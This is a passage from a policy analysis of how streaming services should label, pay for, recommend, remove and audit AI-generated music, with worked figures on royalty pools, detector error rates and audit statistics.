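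Both findings can be true. A recommender might overrate an AI song in its first week and drop it when people skip it, and a network map from May 2026 would show only the later stage. Mass uploading also lowers the average, so the 93% doesn't show how a carefully made AI song does against a similar human one. A study could test this by pairing new AI and human tracks that sound alike and have equally small audiences, then counting how often the service suggests each in its first month, but only the services have that data.

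### Origin, deception or low quality

Excluding music because AI made it is a clear test and protects human musicians' share of the pool, which is Deezer's stated aim. Many listeners would welcome it. Wendel reports that 54% of people surveyed in 2026 expect AI to bring more low-quality, generic music to streaming services.

Only 41% of streaming users wanted to filter out fully AI-generated music, so excluding it from everyone's recommendations makes that choice for the other 59%. Detection errors would also exclude some human musicians. Deezer says it wrongly flags at most one human track in 10,000. If it receives roughly 90,000 human tracks a day, about as many as AI ones, it would wrongly exclude up to nine a day, or about 3,300 a year. An established band would lose some plays, but a new band that isn't recommended in its release week may lose nearly all of its listeners.

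Excluding acts from recommendations for deception targets the harm specific to synthetic performers. Spotify's rule doesn't quite do this, because a persona that declares itself loses its recommendations just like one that reviewers uncover. In the earlier example, if exclusion costs an act $450 of its $500 income and the penalty for hiding is $200, hiding pays unless the service catches more than 69% (450 ÷ 650) of the acts that hide. If declared personas kept their recommendations, an act would lose them only by hiding.

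Spotify could answer that a badge on a playlist row does not help someone listening with her phone in her pocket. It has also said that its programming favors "authentic artists building careers in music", and editors are entitled to their preferences. The badge's limitation is a real problem, since listeners are most likely to mistake an invented singer for a real one during autoplay. A service could address this by asking each listener once, before it first recommends a synthetic performer, whether she wants such acts in her suggestions. Asking would show what listeners want better than a setting that most never open.

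Low quality is the best reason to exclude spam, and it applies equally to a person who uploads 50 copies of the same rain sounds. But quality is a poor test for music, because listeners skip difficult jazz and play dull sleep music all night. A filter based on skips would penalize the jazz and spare the sleep music, which is also where cheap background music does best. A service should instead exclude tracks for conduct it can document, such as duplicate uploads or fake plays, and tell the uploader which it found.

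Streaming services can't rely on distributors to screen out AI music, so they have to decide for themselves what to recommend. Wu and colleagues submitted their own AI songs to 11 distributors, five of which said they didn't accept AI music. Nearly all approved the songs, and the two that refused did so for reasons unrelated to AI. The evidence best supports excluding documented spam from recommendations, whether or not it was made with AI, excluding synthetic performers until they are declared, and letting each listener decide about music that is honestly labeled as AI.

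## Decide whether labeled music is paid, or removed

A track that a service keeps out of its playlists still earns royalties on the plays it gets. Some services go further and either demonetize AI-generated tracks, which leaves them available but pays nothing for them, or delete them. The usual reason for both policies is that AI music takes money from human musicians, so drafters should first work out how much it takes.

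### How much of the pool AI music takes

Under a pro-rata pool, only streams earn money. Let a be AI music's share of all streams, f the fraudulent part of those streams, and d the part of that fraud that the service catches and excludes before it pays anyone. The service then removes afd of all streams, both from AI music's count and from the total:

AI music's share of the pool = a(1 − fd) ÷ (1 − afd)

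In October 2026 Deezer still put AI music at 1% to 3% of its streams, and Wendel repeated its finding that up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. An a of 2%, the middle of Deezer's range, is only an illustration. If 85% of AI music streams are fraudulent and the service catches all of them, AI music gets 0.02 × 0.15 ÷ (1 − 0.017), or about 0.3% of the pool. If it catches none, AI music gets the full 2%.

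| AI share of streams (a), with f = 85% | No fraud caught | Half caught | All caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.6% | 0.15% |
| 2% | 2% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 3% | 3% | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 20% | 12.6% | 3.6% |

A musician who would earn $10,000 a year from the service if it had no AI music loses about $30 when AI music takes 0.3% of the pool and $200 when it takes 2%.

Deezer's 85% is f × d, the fraudulent share of AI music streams multiplied by the share of that fraud Deezer detects. Deezer can't measure f and d separately because it only knows about the fraud it has caught. Some of the other 15% of streams may come from bots it missed. If so, AI music would still get 0.3% of the pool, but more of that money would go to fraudsters. "Up to 85%" may also be a peak rather than an average. If the average were 70%, AI music's share would be 0.6%.

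Other services report similarly low listening. Digital Music News, which published Resnikoff's *TIDAL Fully Bans AI-Generated Music* (2026), found that Deezer, Apple Music, Tencent Music and Spotify had disclosed largely similar consumption figures. Michigan Public reported in May that uploads had risen without a matching sustained rise in listening.

Tidal had tagged about 27 million tracks as wholly AI-generated by late November, and 96% of them had no streams in the preceding three months. By comparison, Luminate found that about a quarter of all tracks on streaming services had no plays in the whole of 2023. GeekRadar's *Tidal will remove fully AI-generated tracks* (2026) points out that the 96% is a share of tracks, so it doesn't show how often people played the remaining 4%, which is about a million tracks.

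A few of those may do very well. Breaking Rust, the AI country act, had more than 2 million monthly listeners on Spotify, and one of its singles passed 4.5 million streams, according to PYMNTS's *Who Made This Song?*. At half a cent a stream, that single would have earned about $22,500. Income from AI music is probably concentrated in a few acts like this one, which compete directly with working country singers. Particular musicians can therefore lose a lot even if the average loss is small.

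### The forecast that a quarter of income is at risk

The best-known forecast is far higher than 0.3%. In a December 2024 study, CISAC, the international confederation of societies that collect songwriters' royalties, and the consultancy PMP Strategy estimated that nearly a quarter of music creators' revenue would be at risk by 2028, or as much as €4 billion in that year. Deezer took part in the study and still cites it in its press releases.

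The estimate depends on AI music's market share. CISAC and PMP Strategy assumed that by 2028 AI music would bring in about 20% of streaming services' revenue and about 60% of the revenue of music libraries, which sell ready-made tracks for films, advertisements and online videos.

The streaming assumption looks too high so far. AI music's share of Deezer's pool would have to grow more than sixtyfold in about two years, from roughly 0.3% to 20%. But its share of streams has at least doubled in about a year, from the figure of around 0.5% that Deezer gave in mid-2025. Two more doublings from 2% would bring it to 8% of streams by 2028, which is 1.3% of the pool if 85% of those streams are still fraudulent and Deezer catches them. If the share quadrupled each year instead, it would reach 32% of streams and 6.6% of the pool.

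The streaming data don't test the assumption about libraries. An advertiser who needs thirty seconds of cheerful guitar may already be using Suno instead of buying a library track, and that lost sale would not appear in Deezer's figures. Much of the feared loss, if it happens, will also be in sales that streaming rules don't cover.

CISAC's members have an interest in a high figure, and Deezer has an interest in showing that its measures keep the figure low. A sensible rule would rely on neither and require each service to publish AI music's share of the pool every year, so that drafters can tighten the payment terms if that share grows.

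### The Michael Smith case

AI music's share of the royalty pool depends heavily on how much fraud a service catches. Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, took millions of dollars from services that didn't catch his fraud.

Federal prosecutors in New York charged him in 2024. According to the indictment, he began by having bots play recordings he owned, but he had too few, because a song with a sudden million plays attracts attention. To spread the plays out and keep each song's count low, he then obtained hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs with the help of the head of an AI music company, and released them under invented names such as Calm Baseball.

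In a 2017 email to himself, Smith calculated that his 1,040 accounts could each play about 636 songs a day, for a total of 661,440 streams. At half a cent per stream, they would earn $3,307 a day, or about $1.2 million a year.

In 2026 he pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud. The Next Web's *From AI deals to streaming fraud* reports that he had collected more than $8 million from Spotify, Apple Music, Amazon Music and YouTube Music. The article, published in June, does not mention a prison sentence or other penalty. Venable (2026), citing the US Department of Justice, says the bots streamed the songs billions of times.

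A label alone wouldn't have stopped him, because the bots would have played the songs with or without one. Asking on the upload form whether the music was AI-generated wouldn't have worked either, since a man committing wire fraud would have lied. A detector might have helped indirectly, because finding hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs linked to one person would have been a good reason to check who was playing them. A rule against paying for AI music would also have cut off his income from every song the detector caught, though he could have switched to cheap human-made recordings, such as rain sounds or altered copies of old tracks.

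Deezer's figures suggest that the transparency and fraud problems differ in practice, although PYMNTS argues that they are the same. Deezer found that 8% of all streams on its platform were fraudulent in 2025. If AI music had 1% to 3% of streams, and 85% of those were fraudulent, it accounted for between a tenth and a third of the fraud. Its share of listening was probably lower in 2025 than it is now, which would make the fraction smaller. Most fake plays were on music that Deezer did not classify as AI-generated, so an anti-fraud rule limited to AI music would miss them.

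Apple Music targets fraud directly. The Next Web reports that the service flagged about two billion fraudulent streams in 2025 and has since doubled its penalties. At Smith's rate of half a cent per stream, those streams would be worth about $10 million.

### Four payment rules

**Deezer** pays for genuine streams of AI-generated tracks but not for fraudulent streams of any music. It describes demonetizing AI music in general as a possible future step that needs "careful consideration". Since July 2026, its policy has also been to take down AI tracks used for streaming fraud.

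**Tidal** stopped paying for wholly AI-generated recordings in the summer of 2026. Music Business Worldwide's *TIDAL to automatically tag AI-generated music… and block it from earning royalties* says the rule took effect when it was published on June 29, but a Tidal help page gave the date as July 15. Tidal also barred these recordings from its direct sales to fans.

YouTube announced on December 4, 2026, that fully AI-generated music would no longer earn money from YouTube Music and YouTube Premium subscriptions. It can still earn advertising income. *YouTube says AI music was ‘pulling money away from human artists’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that YouTube finds these tracks with its own technology, disclosures and watermarks, and that musicians who use AI to help write or produce a song keep their subscription royalties.

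**Spotify** has no payment rule specific to AI. Since 2024 it has paid recording royalties only for tracks with at least 1,000 streams in the past 12 months, and it also requires an undisclosed minimum number of listeners. *YouTube cracks down on AI-generated music* (Flynn, 2026) reports that Spotify presents the threshold as a defense against paying for AI-generated tracks.

The table assumes that services catch the AI music and that real people play the tracks.

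| Track | Deezer | Tidal (summer to December 2026) | YouTube subscription money | Spotify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully AI-generated, 5,000 streams | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Fully AI-generated, 300 streams | Yes | No | No | No |
| Human-made, 300 streams | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Human-made but wrongly flagged as AI, 5,000 streams | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Session band behind an invented singer, 5,000 streams | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

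All four services would pay for the session band's recording, because no payment rule depends on whether the performer exists. Demonetization therefore does nothing about deception like that in The Velvet Sundown's biography unless the music is also AI-generated.

Spotify's threshold needs no detector, so it can't mistake human music for AI. But it takes money from small human acts. A folk singer's song with 800 streams earns nothing, though at half a cent a stream she loses only $4. The threshold also does less against fraud than Spotify suggests. Suppose 60 million of Smith's bot plays a year, about a quarter of the total, were on Spotify. Spread over 200,000 songs, they would come to 300 each and earn nothing. But he could have put 1,200 plays a year on each of 50,000 songs, which would hardly stand out, and collected the full $300,000.

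### Whether AI music should share the pool

AI music takes too little of the pool for dilution alone to justify demonetizing it. Waleed Diab, who runs YouTube's business with record companies, told the Financial Times that "low-effort" music was pulling market share and money away from human artists, but that the financial impact on artists so far was not significant. Constantin reports that music executives had lobbied YouTube for months to make the change and had pressed Spotify to do the same.

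Even a small share of a platform's music payments can be a lot of money. YouTube paid the music industry more than $8 billion in the year to June 2025, and 0.3% of that would be more than $24 million. That figure only illustrates the scale, because YouTube hasn't published AI music's share of its streams or payments.

The better argument is about what subscribers think they are paying for. YouTube's announcement said of subscriptions that "that money should benefit the people who make the music", and many subscribers would probably agree. But under YouTube's rule, if a subscriber chooses to play Breaking Rust all month, her subscription goes entirely to other acts. The person who made the songs did some work too. Telisha Jones writes all the words that Xania Monet sings, yet Tidal's rule would deny royalties to a recording that Suno produced from her poems. The rule covers recordings, so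 it is unclear whether it would also affect the separate royalties owed to Jones as a songwriter.

Many musicians object to paying for AI music partly because companies trained the generators on human recordings without permission. That objection is weaker if a licensed generator made the song and musicians were paid a fee. Tidal acknowledged an ongoing debate over whether such music should earn royalties.

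YouTube's distinction between subscription and advertising income is reasonable. A subscription pool is shared, so whatever one track earns leaves less for the rest. Advertising income comes largely from the ads shown with a particular video, so an AI song that earns it takes little directly from other musicians. YouTube's rule can also take less from honest uploaders. If a track would earn $600 from subscriptions and $400 from ads, declaring AI use costs its uploader $600 under YouTube's rule and $1,000 under Tidal's. If hiding it carried an additional $200 penalty, the uploader would gain on average by lying unless YouTube caught more than 75% of hidden tracks, or Tidal more than 83%.

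There is a simpler way around Tidal's rule. Before the ban, Tidal's *AI Policy* limited action to "wholly" AI-generated recordings because of the limits of detection software and the risk of false positives. It acknowledged that some tracks that are 99% AI-generated might go unlabeled. A wholly generated track earned nothing, while the same track with a human tambourine player might earn the ordinary rate. To avoid this, a drafter could reduce the royalty according to the roles AI fills. For example, a track with AI vocals and a human band might earn half. Services can't yet measure those roles reliably from the audio, so the reduced rate would have to depend on declarations backed by penalties.

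A payment rule also has to specify what happens to the withheld money. Suppose AI music gets 2,000 of 100,000 streams and the pool is $1,000. If the service leaves the AI streams out of the count, the other tracks share the whole $1,000 and earn about $10.20 per 1,000 streams instead of $10. If it counts them but doesn't pay for them, the other tracks still earn $10 and the service keeps $20. A rule meant to protect musicians should require services to leave AI streams out of the count.

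### Deleting the music

Bandcamp, a site where fans buy music directly from artists, banned AI music in January 2026. Hot Press' *Bandcamp bans AI-generated music* (2026) reports that the site prohibits audio "generated wholly or in substantial part by AI" and the use of AI to impersonate other artists or styles. Bandcamp asks users to report suspicious music.

The dilution argument doesn't apply to Bandcamp, because it doesn't pay artists from a shared pool. Bandcamp said it wanted to protect its "community of real people", which is a coherent reason for a shop that sells the connection between a musician and a fan.

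Tidal is the first major streaming service to ban wholly AI-generated tracks. From December 9 it will reject new ones and delete existing ones, and it expects to finish by the new year. Its music lead, Robert Andersen, expects it to remove 29 million tracks and reject 80,000 to 85,000 submissions a day, according to *Tidal bans fully AI-generated music from December 9* (Boles, 2026). Tidal will still accept AI-assisted music, and under its earlier policy it took no action against AI-written compositions. It also offers artists an AI-assisted lyrics generator, according to Music In Africa's *Streaming platforms introduce policies to manage AI-generated music*.

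Boles notes that no report explained the gap between the 27 million tracks already tagged and the 29 million expected to be removed. New uploads could account for roughly 1.2 million of it, at about 82,500 a day over the 15 days between the announcement and the ban.

Bandcamp's ban is broader than Tidal's. A live band with an AI singer probably couldn't sell its album on Bandcamp, since a lead vocal is a substantial part of a song, but the album could stay on Tidal.

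### The case for a ban

AI music still made up 43% of deliveries to Tidal months after the service stopped paying for it. Distributors send the same release to many services at once, so an uploader has no reason to leave Tidal out. A small service on its own can't change the incentive to upload, but it can refuse the files.

Deletion also addresses clutter, which payment rules don't. Under payment rules alone, a fan who searches for a singer can still find an unpaid AI track on the singer's page. Tidal says it has removed more than 65,000 tracks suspected of impersonating artists by name. Tidal conceded that not all songs catch on immediately, but argued that "at this scale" the music its subscribers want gets buried, according to Landymore (2026), in *Tidal Bans AI Music, Moves to Delete 29 Million Slop Songs*.

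The ban takes little away from most subscribers, because hardly anyone plays the tracks. Boles argues that this is why Tidal could act first, and that the decision would be harder for a service where AI music earned real streams. But the low play counts also weaken the case for a ban. If nobody plays 96% of the tracks, removing them does almost nothing for other musicians' royalties. A neutral rule that removed unplayed duplicates and abandoned uploads of every kind would reduce clutter without anyone having to judge how the music was made.

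### The case that services should not choose the tools

On an earnings call on February 10, 2026, Spotify's co-chief executive, Gustav Söderström, made the main argument against a ban. "Spotify should not decide what kind of tools you are allowed to use," he said, according to PYMNTS. He compared AI with the electric guitar, the synthesizer and audio-editing software, and said that "a bit of AI" raised an even more complicated question. He accepted that listeners would like to know which tools a musician used, and said Spotify was working on ways to show this.

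The comparison works well for AI-assisted music. A songwriter who generates a string part is using software much as earlier songwriters used synthesizers, and neither Tidal nor YouTube penalizes her. The comparison is less convincing for a song made from one typed sentence, because an electric guitar doesn't write and play the song by itself. Still, a ban on wholly generated recordings treats Jones, who may reject many versions of a song, like someone who uploads a thousand songs without listening to them.

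Diab gave a similar reason for YouTube's choice, telling Flynn that the company wants to allow "potentially new things to grow". YouTube also has a long history of letting anyone upload, which makes it reluctant to ban whole categories.

Both companies have a commercial interest in this position. YouTube's owner, Google, makes the music generator Lyria, and Spotify has a deal with Universal for AI remixes. That doesn't make the argument wrong. Spotify no longer follows it completely, though, because it uses AI detectors as one signal when deciding which tracks to keep out of recommendations.

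The argument against bans is strongest for the biggest services. A musician whom Bandcamp turns away can release her music elsewhere, and Bandcamp's customers may like its policy. If Spotify, Apple Music and YouTube all banned wholly generated music, Jones would lose most of her audience. A law requiring every service to delete such music would have the same effect, so a disclosure rule should allow services to ban it but not require them to.

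### How many human recordings a ban would delete

Music Business Worldwide put the 27 million tagged tracks at 6.3% of Tidal's catalog, according to Boles. That implies a catalog of about 430 million tracks (27 million ÷ 0.063), but Tidal has long advertised more than 100 million, so the two figures must count different things. The larger one may include every file that distributors have delivered, including duplicates and recordings that aren't available in every country.

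The number of mistakes depends on which figure is right and on the false positive rate. Tidal uses a detector from Ircam Amplify, a French company whose chief executive says the rate is below 0.02%. Deezer claims a rate below 0.01% for its own detector.

| Human tracks scanned | 0.01% wrongly flagged | 0.02% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 403 million (430 million less 27 million) | 40,000 | 81,000 | 403,000 |
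| 73 million (100 million less 27 million) | 7,000 | 15,000 | 73,000 |

If Tidal's detector wrongly flags 0.1% of human recordings, deleting every tagged track would remove about 400,000 of them, and one deletion in 67 would be a mistake. Even at the vendor's rate, Tidal could delete tens of thousands. Some detectors wrongly flagged 20% or more of unfamiliar human music in outside tests. If Tidal's catalog holds 430 million tracks, its rate must be far below that, because a 20% rate would have produced about 81 million wrong flags, three times the total number of tracks it tagged. If the catalog holds only 100 million tracks, a 20% rate would produce about 15 million wrong flags, which is less than the total tagged, so the number of tagged tracks doesn't rule it out.

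Mistakes would also continue after the first removal. If 82,500 AI tracks a day make up 43% of deliveries to Tidal, it also receives about 109,000 human-made tracks a day. At a false-positive rate of 0.02%, it would wrongly reject about 22 of these a day, or about 8,000 a year.

Flagged tracks that people play are probably much more likely to be human recordings than those nobody plays, and deleting them does more harm. If half of human recordings get at least one stream in three months, about 200,000 of the 403,000 wrongly flagged tracks in the worst case would have had plays. Only about a million flagged tracks had any plays, so nearly one in five of those would be human. At the vendor's 0.02%, the figure would be about one in 27.

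Tidal can easily reduce these errors by exempting recordings that predate music generators. It says 94% of the tagged tracks came from Suno, so it could also run Suno's watermark check, if Suno allows it, before deleting tagged tracks.

Boles found no report of an appeals process for the ban, but Tidal's support page offers an "AI flag review" request, which GeekRadar says is still in the current version. That process was set up when a wrongly flagged musician lost her royalties and had a label placed beside her song. If Tidal deletes the song, fans who follow a link to it find nothing, and it may disappear from their playlists.

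Bandcamp requires less proof. It reserves the right to remove music "on suspicion of being AI generated", according to *Bandcamp bans purely AI-generated music from its platform*. Listeners who report music are often wrong, so suspicion alone is a poor reason to take down an album. Bandcamp could reasonably hide an album while it asks for project files, but it should restore it if the artist supplies them.

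### What a ban does to honest declarations

Tidal will reject any delivery whose metadata identifies it as wholly AI-generated, so an uploader who discloses this is certain to be refused. An uploader who hides it will get the track onto the service if the detector misses it, and will usually be no worse off than an honest uploader if the detector catches it. Unless detection is certain or lying is penalized, uploaders benefit from hiding AI use.

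In the outside test by Liu and colleagues, Ircam Amplify's product missed 28.9% of AI tracks. If Tidal's version missed the same proportion, the 27 million tracks it tagged would be part of a total of about 38 million AI tracks, and the other 11 million would stay in the catalog after the ban. Those tracks would have no label, and listeners would have less reason than before to doubt them, because Tidal had told its customers it didn't carry such music.

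A service that bans AI music therefore needs a penalty for false declarations beyond deleting the track. It could charge the distributor a fee for each false declaration, as Apple does for fraudulent streams, or refuse new releases from an account holder who has lied repeatedly. Tidal says it will start enforcing its demand that distributors identify AI content, but it hasn't said how.

Deletion should also happen in stages:

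1. The service tells the uploader, through the distributor, that it plans to remove the track, and allows at least 30 days for an appeal.
2. During that time the track stays playable. The service holds its royalties separately and pays them if the appeal succeeds.
3. A person reviews any flagged track that has had real listeners, starting with the most played, before the service deletes it.
4. The service keeps the file and its play count for a year after deletion, so that a musician who discovers the mistake late can get back the same recording, with the same link and its place in listeners' playlists.

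Reviewing a million played tracks at ten minutes each would take about 170,000 hours, or a year's work for nearly a hundred people. A service of Tidal's size may not be able to afford that. It could review only the tracks with more than, say, 100 streams, and leave the rest in the catalog, labeled and unpaid, until it has checked them.

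## Test whether the rule works

On December 7, 2026, The Guardian reported on a leaked study of AI labels from one of the three major record companies (Universal, Sony or Warner), but did not say which. The study is the closest thing so far to an outside test of AI labels on music, though it falls well short of a proper audit.

### The leaked study

The study covered Spotify, Apple Music, YouTube, Deezer and Tidal. All five had left popular AI tracks unlabeled. According to Houghton, the same release, such as one by Sienna Rose or Enlly Blue, could be labeled on one service but not on another. The study rated Deezer the most consistent.

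The Guardian then sent the services specific unlabeled tracks and artist pages.

| Service | Reply | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spotify | It labels AI personas only if listeners might mistake them for humans | Profiles that posed as human musicians still had no label when the story appeared |
| Apple Music | It is asking labels and distributors to review the tracks and add AI tags | Depends on those partners |
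| YouTube | All uploads must follow its community guidelines | It labeled the tracks |
| Deezer | Uploaders can use tools that remove AI traces from the audio | It expects a future update to catch the tracks |
| Tidal | None | Its ban was about to begin |

Anadolu Ajansı's *The Guardian*, a Turkish wire story, gives a different account of Apple, reporting that neither Apple nor Tidal commented on whether it would label AI content. Both accounts could be right if Apple described its review without promising a label. Apple apparently doesn't show listeners AI labels yet, so a missing label is weak evidence about any particular track.

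Spotify's answer is the weakest. Its rule exempts acts that nobody would mistake for human, but these profiles were posing as human, so they should have had the badge under Spotify's own definition.

Neither account gives the number of tracks in the study or explains how the record company decided that a track was AI. Anadolu Ajansı describes songs that some services identified as AI and others left unmarked. If Deezer's tags were the main evidence, Deezer would almost automatically rank as the most consistent. But the tags can't have been the only evidence, because Deezer had missed some tracks too.

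The record company's interest is a bigger concern for what it chose to check than for what it found. Major labels have campaigned for AI labels, and in March Sony Music's Dennis Kooker made them his central demand at the launch of an industry report, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Label the slop*. A company with that aim has good reason to look for popular unlabeled acts and little reason to look for human musicians wrongly labeled as AI. But anyone can check an artist's page for a label, and YouTube and Deezer effectively conceded their misses. The study is therefore good evidence that the services miss popular AI acts, but not of how often they do.

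### Audits of video and social platforms

Researchers have tested video and social platforms more systematically. Some upload AI-generated files and check whether the platform labels them. Others collect posts that are already online, judge which ones are AI-generated, and count how many of those are labeled.

| Audit | Date | AI posts tested | Share labeled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanusch and colleagues, posts found on TikTok | June 2025 | 344, including duplicates | About half |
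| Stanusch and colleagues, posts found on Instagram | June 2025 | 13 | 23% |
| Indicator, uploads to five platforms | October 2025 | 516 | 33% |
| Indicator, uploads to five platforms | March 2026 | More than 200 images and videos | From 14% on Instagram to 67% on LinkedIn and Pinterest |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, posts found on four platforms | August 2026 | 43 deep fakes on sensitive topics | 33% |
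| Rijsbosch and colleagues, uploads to four platforms | September 2026 | 59 | 61% |

The first audit is *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* by Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025), for the research group AI Forensics. They examined the top search results for 13 hashtags in Spain, Germany and Poland. Two people judged each post independently, without seeing its label or hashtags.

In October 2025, the news site Indicator tested platforms with 516 AI images and videos it had made, and the platforms labeled 169 of them. TikTok labeled only videos from its own AI tool. Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 and reported the results in *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*. Every platform except Instagram had improved, but labeling still depended on the AI tool, the platform and the device used for uploading. For example, IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*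 reports that Instagram recognized some images from Meta's AI, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not.

In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) used both methods on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. They made 17 realistic images and videos with ten AI tools and uploaded them from new accounts. After 24 hours, Instagram had labeled 14 of 17, TikTok 10 of 17, X 7 of 17 and YouTube 5 of 8. They also collected posts by searching for words such as "flood" and "war". Experts identified 43 deep fakes among 400 of these posts, and the platforms had labeled only 14 of the 43.

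The difference between 61% and 33% probably comes from differences in the files. Fifteen of the 17 test files still carried a detectable mark from the AI tool, which a platform can read automatically. A post found online may have lost its mark, because platforms strip out most of them. Upload tests therefore show roughly the best a platform can do. Their samples are also small, and with 59 uploads the margin of error is about 12 points.

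Tests on posts that researchers find on platforms are more realistic, but they depend on people recognizing AI content. Rijsbosch and colleagues had two experts judge each post, and the experts found no clear signs of AI in five posts that had a platform's AI label. This method would work badly for music because most listeners can't pick out AI songs by ear. An audit of music services has to identify AI acts another way.

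### How to run an outside audit

1. **List confirmed AI acts.** The auditor uses evidence that doesn't come from a detector or another service's label. Some creators, such as Telisha Jones, have explained publicly how they work. A generator's watermark can confirm other tracks, and auditors can release songs that they generated themselves. The list should include little-known acts as well as hits, and state separately whether the recording is AI-generated and whether the performer is invented.
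2. **Add human acts as controls.** Recordings made before music generators existed are the safest choice. The auditor also needs recent songs with session files, and should include home recordings and anonymous musicians, who are more likely to get a wrong label.
3. **Check every service on the same day.** Two people look up each act on a phone and a computer without knowing which acts are AI. They save a screenshot and record where the label appears. Checking both devices matters because Stanusch and colleagues found that Instagram's web version showed no AI labels at all.
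4. **Score each service twice.** One score uses the service's own rule and the other uses the rule that the drafters want. A cartoon rabbit with Suno songs and no badge is not a miss under Spotify's rule, but it is under a rule that covers recordings.
5. **Report the errors and time the corrections.** The auditor reports missing labels through the same form as any listener. Musicians with wrong labels file their own appeals.
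6. **Repeat every three months.** Half of the list stays the same and half is new. A service can easily fix the tracks that an auditor has already reported, so only new tracks show whether its system has improved.

### What to measure

Suppose the auditor confirms 200 AI tracks that the rule covers, and a service has labeled 120 of them. Its track coverage is 120 ÷ 200 = 60%. For a random sample, the margin of error is:

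1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 200) = 0.068, or about 7 points

The true figure is therefore probably between 53% and 67%, but this range accounts only for chance. If the list contains mostly acts that have been in the news, the service may have labeled them because of the publicity, and it could be labeling a much smaller share of other AI music.

The 80 missed tracks might also be the popular ones. If they have 70% of the streams, the service labeled only 30% of the AI listening in the sample, even though it labeled 60% of the tracks. The 7-point margin doesn't apply to the listening figure, because a single hit with a quarter of the streams could move it by 25 points. The auditor should also leave out streams that the service has identified as fake.

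Some labels are of little use because people have to open a menu to find them. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that only 60% of Instagram's AI labels were directly visible. If the same is true of the 120 labels in the example, 72 are visible and the service's visible coverage is 36%.

An audit can also show whether a penalty is high enough if it separates the labels that uploaders declared from those that the service added. Suppose uploaders declared 50 of the 200 tracks and the service caught another 70. The service then caught 47% of the 150 undeclared tracks, which is below the 71% needed to make hiding unprofitable in the earlier example.

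If the service wrongly labeled 5 of 200 human controls, its measured error rate is 2.5%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 6%. Even no errors in 200 controls would be weak evidence, since a service that wrongly labels 1.5% of human tracks has about a 5% chance of making none. Confirming Deezer's claimed rate of under 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 controls with no errors, which is feasible only if software can read the labels.

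The auditor should publish the median correction time for all wrong labels, along with the number still uncorrected, because an average can only include errors that have been fixed. Suppose the service corrects three of the five wrong labels after 2, 4 and 9 days, and two musicians are still waiting. The average for the corrected labels is 5 days, but the median for all five is 9 days.

| Measure | Calculation | Result in the example |
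|---|---|---|
| Track coverage | 120 of 200 AI tracks | 60% |
| Visible coverage | 72 of 200 AI tracks | 36% |
| Listening coverage | Streams of labeled tracks ÷ all streams in the AI sample | 30% |
| Catch rate | 70 of 150 undeclared AI tracks | 47% |
| Wrong-label rate | 5 of 200 human tracks | 2.5% |
| Median correction time | All five wrong labels | 9 days, with two uncorrected |

If the next audit used 200 all-new tracks and found 66% coverage, the 6-point rise could be due to chance, because the margin of error for the difference between two such samples is more than 9 points. Tracks that stay on the list give a clearer answer because the auditor can count how many gained or lost a label.

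### Signs that a rule is failing

**Services disagree about the same track.** *Label the slop* reports that Deezer had tagged a song by an act called Sunlashed as AI-generated, but Spotify, Apple Music and Amazon Music had not. A disagreement like this suggests a failure only if the rules of all the services involved cover the track. Under a common rule, the auditor can treat every disagreement as an error by one of the services and investigate which.

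**Large uploaders declare almost nothing.** Rijsbosch and colleagues found AI labels on Instagram and TikTok, and creators had added roughly 40% of those whose source was known. Suppose a distributor delivers 50,000 tracks a month, a detector flags 20,000, and uploaders have declared 400. Declarations equal 2% of the flags, so probably either the distributor isn't asking properly or its customers are lying. Distributors that refuse fully AI-generated music will have few declarations, but they should also have few flags.

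**Corrections follow press inquiries.** YouTube labeled the leaked study's tracks after The Guardian asked about them, and Apple sent them to its partners for review. Ed Newton-Rex, a former technology executive who campaigns on copyright, told the newspaper that the services' approach was "very permissive" and relied too much on uploaders. Ordinary listeners and musicians need the same treatment as the press. An auditor could test whether they get it by randomly splitting the 80 missed tracks, reporting 40 through the listener form and asking the press office about the other 40. If the service fixes 35 of the press office's tracks in two weeks and 5 of the others, its reporting system isn't working.

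**Musicians may be unable to get a wrong label removed.** *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found 13 social platforms that add AI labels automatically, but only two, Pinterest and Vimeo, that let people appeal when human work was wrongly labeled. A low number of appeals may mean that people have no way to file one.

### What services would have to publish

Auditors can check whether a page has a label, but they can't see fraud-adjusted streams or declarations that a service received and never displayed. A rule therefore has to specify exactly which data fields services must report.

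The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to file their moderation decisions in a public database, but Rijsbosch and colleagues could not filter it for labeling decisions. Only Instagram's entries allowed a useful breakdown. About 9% of its decisions concerned synthetic media, and 99.97% of those were removals or demotions, so they give no information about labels. The data that platforms give researchers also omits AI labels, so the team had to collect them directly from posts.

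For music, each service should publish the following every three months:

- The number of tracks from each distributor that uploaders declared as AI, that the detector flagged, and that the service labeled, with the overlap between the three groups.
- The share of genuine streams that went to labeled tracks.
- The number of artist profiles it reviewed, the audience threshold for a review, and the number of identity badges that artists declared, that reviewers imposed, and that the service removed on appeal.
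- The number of appeals against AI labels, their results, and the median correction time, including open cases.
- The dates covered by every total. Spotify used its figure of 75 million removed tracks yet again in its reply to The Guardian.

Each track's label should also be available in machine-readable form, with its date and source. Auditors could then check tens of thousands of controls and see whether a label appeared before or after a complaint.

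Services should also give auditors confidential access to a random sample of what people play. This would remove the bias toward acts already known to be AI, but it would be expensive. If AI music makes up 2% of streams, an auditor would have to sample about 10,000 streams to get 200 of AI tracks, and then investigate the doubtful ones. The auditor could cut the cost by investigating every track that a detector flagged and a smaller random sample of the rest.

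A regulator could choose a university or testing laboratory as the auditor, so that no service picks its own, and charge the services according to their revenue. The auditor should not be a record company or a business that sells detectors. It should publish its method in advance but keep the list of tracks secret until it has finished checking them.
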